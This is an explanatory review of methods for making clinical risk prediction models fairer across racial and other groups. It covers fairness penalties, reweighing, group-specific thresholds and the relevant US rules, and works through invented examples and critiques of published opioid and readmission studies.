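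Soley, Rattsev and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting postoperative chronic opioid use with fair machine learning models*, report that reweighing improved fairness by race and gender "without compromising performance". Their model predicts long-term opioid use after surgery, which differs from opioid use disorder. It uses health records, wearable device data and genetic data from about 271 volunteers in All of Us, a national research program.

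The abstract gives no error rates by group, and the sample of 271 people is too small to measure them well. In a separate study of surgical patients at Stanford, 14.7% were still getting opioid prescriptions three to six months after their operation. At that rate, the sample would include about 40 people with the outcome, who would then be split by race and gender and again between training and testing. Adding genetic data raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95, but the confidence interval for the new model starts at 0.89, so the genetic data may not have improved the predictions.

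### Penalizing differences during training

A model normally learns by making its prediction error as small as possible. A fairness penalty adds a second term, so the model instead minimizes

prediction error + λ × (difference between groups),

where the developer chooses λ, the price of a difference. One version of the penalty takes the average score of patients who had the outcome, group by group, and squares each group's distance from the overall average. It then does the same for patients who did not have the outcome and adds everything up.

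The scores for the invented groups A and B were exactly right, but the two groups' average scores differed (20% against 26.4% for readmitted patients, 8.9% against 15.6% for the others), so the penalty is 0.0045. The prediction error, on the usual logarithmic scale, is 0.343. If the model ignored the charts and gave all 2,000 patients the same score of 13.75%, the penalty would fall to zero but the prediction error would rise to 0.400.

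| λ | Total for the correct scores | Total for one score for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.343 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.388 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 0.432 | 0.400 |

At λ = 20, the useless model does better on the training objective than the correct one. In practice, training would produce a model between the two, whose scores separate high-risk from low-risk patients less sharply than the information in the charts allows.

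Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, found much the same in real data. They tested six penalties of this kind on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. The outcomes included 30-day readmission, and the data included Stanford's hospital records and a large insurance claims database. Penalizing differences between groups' scores made several measures of performance worse within nearly every group, usually including the groups the penalty was supposed to help.

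The effects on other kinds of fairness varied across experiments. Pfohl and colleagues looked at calibration and at ranking across groups, which a separate AUC for each group does not capture. In the invented example, both groups have an AUC of 0.72. But the model ranks a readmitted patient from group A above a patient from group B who was not readmitted only 59% of the time, counting ties as half. It ranks a readmitted patient from group B above a patient from group A who was not readmitted 85% of the time. If the two groups compete for the same 50 phone calls, these figures matter more than the matching AUCs.

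Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues used a different technique at this stage, exponentiated gradient reduction. The developer sets a limit on how far the groups' error rates may differ. The software trains a model, measures the differences, raises the weight of the records behind any difference over the limit, and trains again. After many rounds, it makes predictions by picking among the resulting models at random, with set probabilities. A patient whose chart has not changed could therefore be flagged on one run and not on the next, which would be hard to explain to the patient or to a nurse.

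### Moving the threshold

A hospital that buys its model from a vendor usually cannot retrain it, but it can choose the score that triggers a flag. The Chicago group closed the racial gap in its notes classifier by adjusting this threshold separately for each racial group.

The earlier bell-curve estimate for groups A and B, with an AUC of 0.70 in both, shows the downside of equalizing false negative rates. The hospital first flags everyone with a risk above 20%, then lowers group A's threshold until the two groups' false negative rates match.

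| Per 1,000 patients | Group A, threshold 20% | Group A, threshold 11.6% | Group B, threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 305 | 326 |
| Flagged and readmitted | 23 | 56 | 98 |
| False negative rate | 76.5% | 44.1% | 44.1% |
| False positive rate | 7.2% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 18% | 30% |

Both error rates now match between the two groups, and the hospital catches 32 more returning patients in group A with 217 more flags. But it flags none of the 325 patients in group B with risks between 11.6% and 20%, although it flags group A patients with the same risks. About 50 of those 325 will return.

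Other researchers have adjusted a single threshold for everyone, which avoids treating people with the same predicted risk differently but has its own drawback. In *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction*, Yaseliani, Noor-E-Alam and Hasan (2024) trained neural networks on answers from 32,893 people in the 2020 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, 207 of whom had opioid use disorder. The inputs included heroin use and past drug treatment, so the task was closer to recognizing the disorder than to forecasting it.

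Their algorithm tries about 1,000 thresholds for each characteristic, such as race or sex. It keeps the one that makes sensitivity and specificity most similar between the two groups, provided that overall sensitivity is at least 70% and accuracy at least 50%. For race, the algorithm lowered their better network's threshold from 50% to 5.9%.

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
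|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79% | 97% | 33% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 2.9% | 9.9% | 2.3% | 11.4% |

Yaseliani and colleagues add the two differences together and report that racial bias fell by 41.6 percentage points. However, the test data included only three Black people with the disorder, a number they acknowledge is very low. The network found one of them before the change and all three afterwards, so nearly the whole gain comes from two people. With so few cases, the true sensitivity for Black respondents before the change could have been anywhere from 1% to 91%. The article describes only a training set and a test set, so the researchers apparently chose the thresholds on the same people they used to report the results.

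Lowering a shared threshold far enough always equalizes sensitivity, because the model eventually flags everyone, including every true case. For marital status, the algorithm chose a threshold of 0.6%, at which the network found every case in both groups but also flagged about a third of the people without the disorder. With the other network, the false positive rate rose from under 1% to about 40% in both racial groups, and the combined racial difference fell only slightly, from 28.1 to 26.6 points.

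The final classifier takes a weighted vote among the thresholds for all five characteristics. With the better network, it found 38 of the 41 cases in the test data, up from 29, but false positives rose from 175 to about 640, or about 52 more for each extra case found. Positive predictive value fell from 14% to 5.6%. Yaseliani and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that missing a patient is worse than an unneeded follow-up, which is reasonable if the follow-up is a conversation. Frimpong and Hlormenu's 2026 review cites this study for "meaningful reductions in racial disparities" and as evidence that bias can be corrected, but the study can hardly support either claim for race.

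In *Assessing racial bias in healthcare predictive models* (2024), Wang, Weiner and colleagues also tested different shared thresholds, using much better data. They applied LACE, HOSPITAL and the two versions of the Medicare model to 2.4 million Maryland discharges from 2016 to 2019. They found a trade-off between fairness and overall performance as the threshold changed, and judged the default thresholds reasonable for all the models.

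Part of that conflict comes from how the gaps are measured. A model that flags nobody or everybody shows no gap, so gaps in percentage points are widest at thresholds in between, where the model is also most useful. A hospital that picks a threshold for its small gap may therefore be picking one that makes the model less useful. In the team's other 2024 audit, the Medicare model's threshold already gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity on the Maryland data, so it would look reasonable when judged on similar terms.

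### All three methods on the same records

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues provide the best comparison, because they ran all three kinds of repair on one large dataset. Their most accurate model, gradient-boosted trees, had an AUC of only 0.69 for dropout. Before any repair, it wrongly predicted dropout for about 57% of Black patients and 30% of white patients who did not drop out, and it missed about 21% of Black patients and 44% of white patients who did. These percentages are inferred from the published ratios and gaps.

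| Dropout model, Black and white patients | Gap in false positive rates | Ratio of false positive rates | Ratio of sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 26.8 points | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Reweighing | 3.2 points | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Limit during training | 4.5 points | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Group thresholds | 1.4 points | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Each ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, so 1 means the rates are equal. All three repairs raise the model's ratios to at least 0.80, the usual minimum.

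The original gap was larger than the difference in dropout rates can explain. Dropout rates of 60% and 53% would produce a gap of about 16 points at this threshold if the scores were calibrated and followed bell curves. The other 11 points probably arose because the model overstated Black patients' risk compared with white patients' risk, or because it spread the two groups' scores differently. A correction that removed only those 11 points would be easier to defend than one that removed the whole gap.

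Setting a separate threshold for each group often narrowed the gap by raising white patients' false positive rate while lowering Black patients', and in some cases both groups ended up worse off. Separate thresholds worked poorly on the neural network, where a 19.9-point gap remained, probably because its scores cluster near 0 and 1 and leave little room for adjustment. In the gradient-boosted trees, reweighing widened the gap in false positive rates between patients over 55 and younger ones from 5.3 to 7.5 points, although the article's text describes the change as a reduction.

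Another problem is that the researchers counted only patients who stopped coming as dropouts. They grouped patients who were expelled by the clinic, went to jail or died with those who completed treatment. A high score for someone who is later jailed therefore counts as a false positive, even though that person's treatment also ended early. If jail or expulsion ends treatment more often for Black patients, some of the measured gap comes from a flaw in the label, and equalizing the error rates would build that flaw into the adjusted model.

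The same team also predicted which patients would stay in treatment for more than 180 days, and here errors have the opposite consequences. A false positive is a patient who was predicted to stay but left, and if a clinic used this score to choose whom to help, that patient would get no help. False positive rates were 13 to 15 points higher for Black patients than for white patients, so a clinic using the retention model would more often overlook Black patients, even though the dropout model flagged them too often. Both errors can occur because Black patients in the register more often dropped out and also more often stayed past 180 days, and one patient can do both.

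### Race as a predictor and race in the threshold

A developer can include race as a model input, and a hospital can use race to choose the threshold for flagging patients, but the two uses can work against each other. In the register study, the race input raised the predicted risk of dropout for Black patients and lowered it for white patients. The group thresholds then made Black patients less likely to be flagged and white patients more likely.

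Race may be useful as an input because the same fact in a chart can mean different things in different groups. This may be true of emergency visits in STORM, which does not use race and seems to overstate Black veterans' risk. Including race, and letting the weight of each visit vary by race, could correct the scores.

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues found that removing race and the other demographic inputs hardly changed their model's overall accuracy, which is a practical argument for leaving them out. They suspect the model had used race as a proxy for circumstances such as unemployment. They also argue against building a separate model for each group, because racial categories overlap and separate models can make differences in circumstances look like differences in biology.

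The gaps in the register models persisted when race was left out. Other inputs carry some of the same information, so a model can still treat two groups differently without using race. Among patients wrongly predicted to drop out, 91% of Black patients and 81% of white patients had used heroin, while 28% of Black patients and 59% of white patients had injected drugs.

In their 2026 opinion article, Zhu and colleagues suggest that separate thresholds could equalize error rates without losing overall accuracy. They want people "at comparable risk" to have the same chance of being flagged. As with the notes classifier, separate thresholds achieve this only if the scores understate one group's risk. If the scores are right, separate thresholds give people at the same risk different chances of being flagged, as with the 325 patients in group B. Unreliable records of race weaken its use in both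 scores and thresholds, since a patient with the wrong race on file would get the wrong score or threshold.

A hospital can resolve much of this dispute by checking calibration in each group before changing anything. If patients in one group who score 20% have a true risk of 14%, correcting that group's scores lets the hospital treat patients at equal risk equally, although the correction requires using race. Flagging one group at a lower true risk than another needs a separate justification, for example that the records miss many of that group's cases or that a missed case does that group more harm. The calibration check also depends on accurate labels, and the labels for opioid use disorder are often wrong.

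### What US rules require

Two federal rules apply to these choices, but neither limits how far error rates may differ between groups. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services extended its rule under that section to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper scores as well as software. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

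The duty to identify tools depends on a tool's inputs, not its errors. Epic's readmission model uses age, so the duty covers it. LACE has no input for race, sex or age, so a hospital might not identify it even though its error rates differ by race. Only the general ban on discrimination would then apply. The rule does not forbid race as an input or mention separate thresholds. A hospital that lowered the threshold for one race could present this as reducing discrimination, while a patient just below the other group's threshold could call it discrimination.

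The other rule, published in January 2024, covers the certification of health record software. Since January 2025, it has required certified products that supply a predictive model to show users facts about the model, including its purpose, whether it uses race or other demographic inputs, and how the developer tested its validity and fairness. The rule requires only disclosure, so a model with very unequal errors can comply. The disclosures could still give hospitals some of the information missing from the published studies of Epic's models. In December 2025 the department proposed removing them as part of a wider cut in certification requirements, so a hospital that relies on them should check whether the change has taken effect.

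The consent requirements of 42 CFR Part 2 also make it harder to pool the data needed for a large audit of opioid models. A 2024 rule brought that regulation closer to ordinary medical privacy law, but Frimpong and Hlormenu note that enforcement of the new rule began only in 2026.

### Whether equal error rates bring equal benefit

Suppose two groups each have 100 patients who will return to the hospital, and a model flags 60 in each, so both groups have a false negative rate of 40%. Nurses then reach 80% of the flagged patients in one group but only 50% in the other, where more people have no working phone number on file. If one call in ten prevents a return, the calls prevent about five returns in the first group and three in the second. To close this gap by lowering the second group's threshold, the hospital would have to flag 96 of that group's 100 returning patients. Correcting the phone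 numbers would solve the problem directly.

Drop-offs this large between flag and follow-up are common. Wisconsin's providers ordered an addiction consult through the alert in 34 of 157 flagged stays, and under the Veterans Health Administration's wider mandate, 30% of the newly covered patients had a case review. If follow-up rates differ between groups, that difference could easily outweigh a gap of a few percentage points in who gets flagged.

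A model's usefulness can also differ between groups even when its accuracy is similar. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) took a model of prolonged opioid use after surgery, trained on Stanford patients, and tested it on 397,150 veterans who had surgery between 2008 and 2019. They measured net benefit at many thresholds, arguing that error rates at a single threshold can look fair even when the model works badly for some patients at the thresholds clinicians would use.

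The model's AUC was 0.70 for veterans overall and ranged from 0.63 to 0.71 across the patient groups for which the researchers describe differences. It was lowest for patients who were already taking opioids before surgery. For them, the model was clearly better than treating everyone as high risk only at thresholds of about 50% or more, compared with about 20% for Stanford's patients overall. Retraining on veterans' records raised the overall AUC to 0.82 but did not remove the difference.

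This result is partly arithmetic. Treating everyone as high risk has a positive net benefit whenever the risk threshold is below the group's base rate, and about half of the veterans already taking opioids went on to prolonged use. A clinic with a 30% risk threshold does not need a model for these patients, because their average risk is already above it. It would do better to offer all of them support and use the model for the rest, which equalizing the model's error rates between the two groups would not show.

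Few researchers have measured who received the follow-up. The five repair experiments examined only which patients were flagged, and Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues state that they did not examine how clinicians would respond to the scores. Pfohl and colleagues warn against mistaking a model's performance for a benefit to patients. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* comes closer, using data from September 2020 to October 2022 to look for bias resulting from one academic medical center's use of a predictive model in its population health program. That program covered primary care patients, not hospital discharges.

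The nearest figures for opioid care are the Wisconsin study's counts of addiction consults by race, which cannot show whether the alert changed who got a consult. To improve on these figures, a hospital would need to record, for each group, who had the outcome or was at risk of it, whom the model flagged, who received the service, and what happened to them. Most hospitals that run a follow-up program already have the last three in their records.
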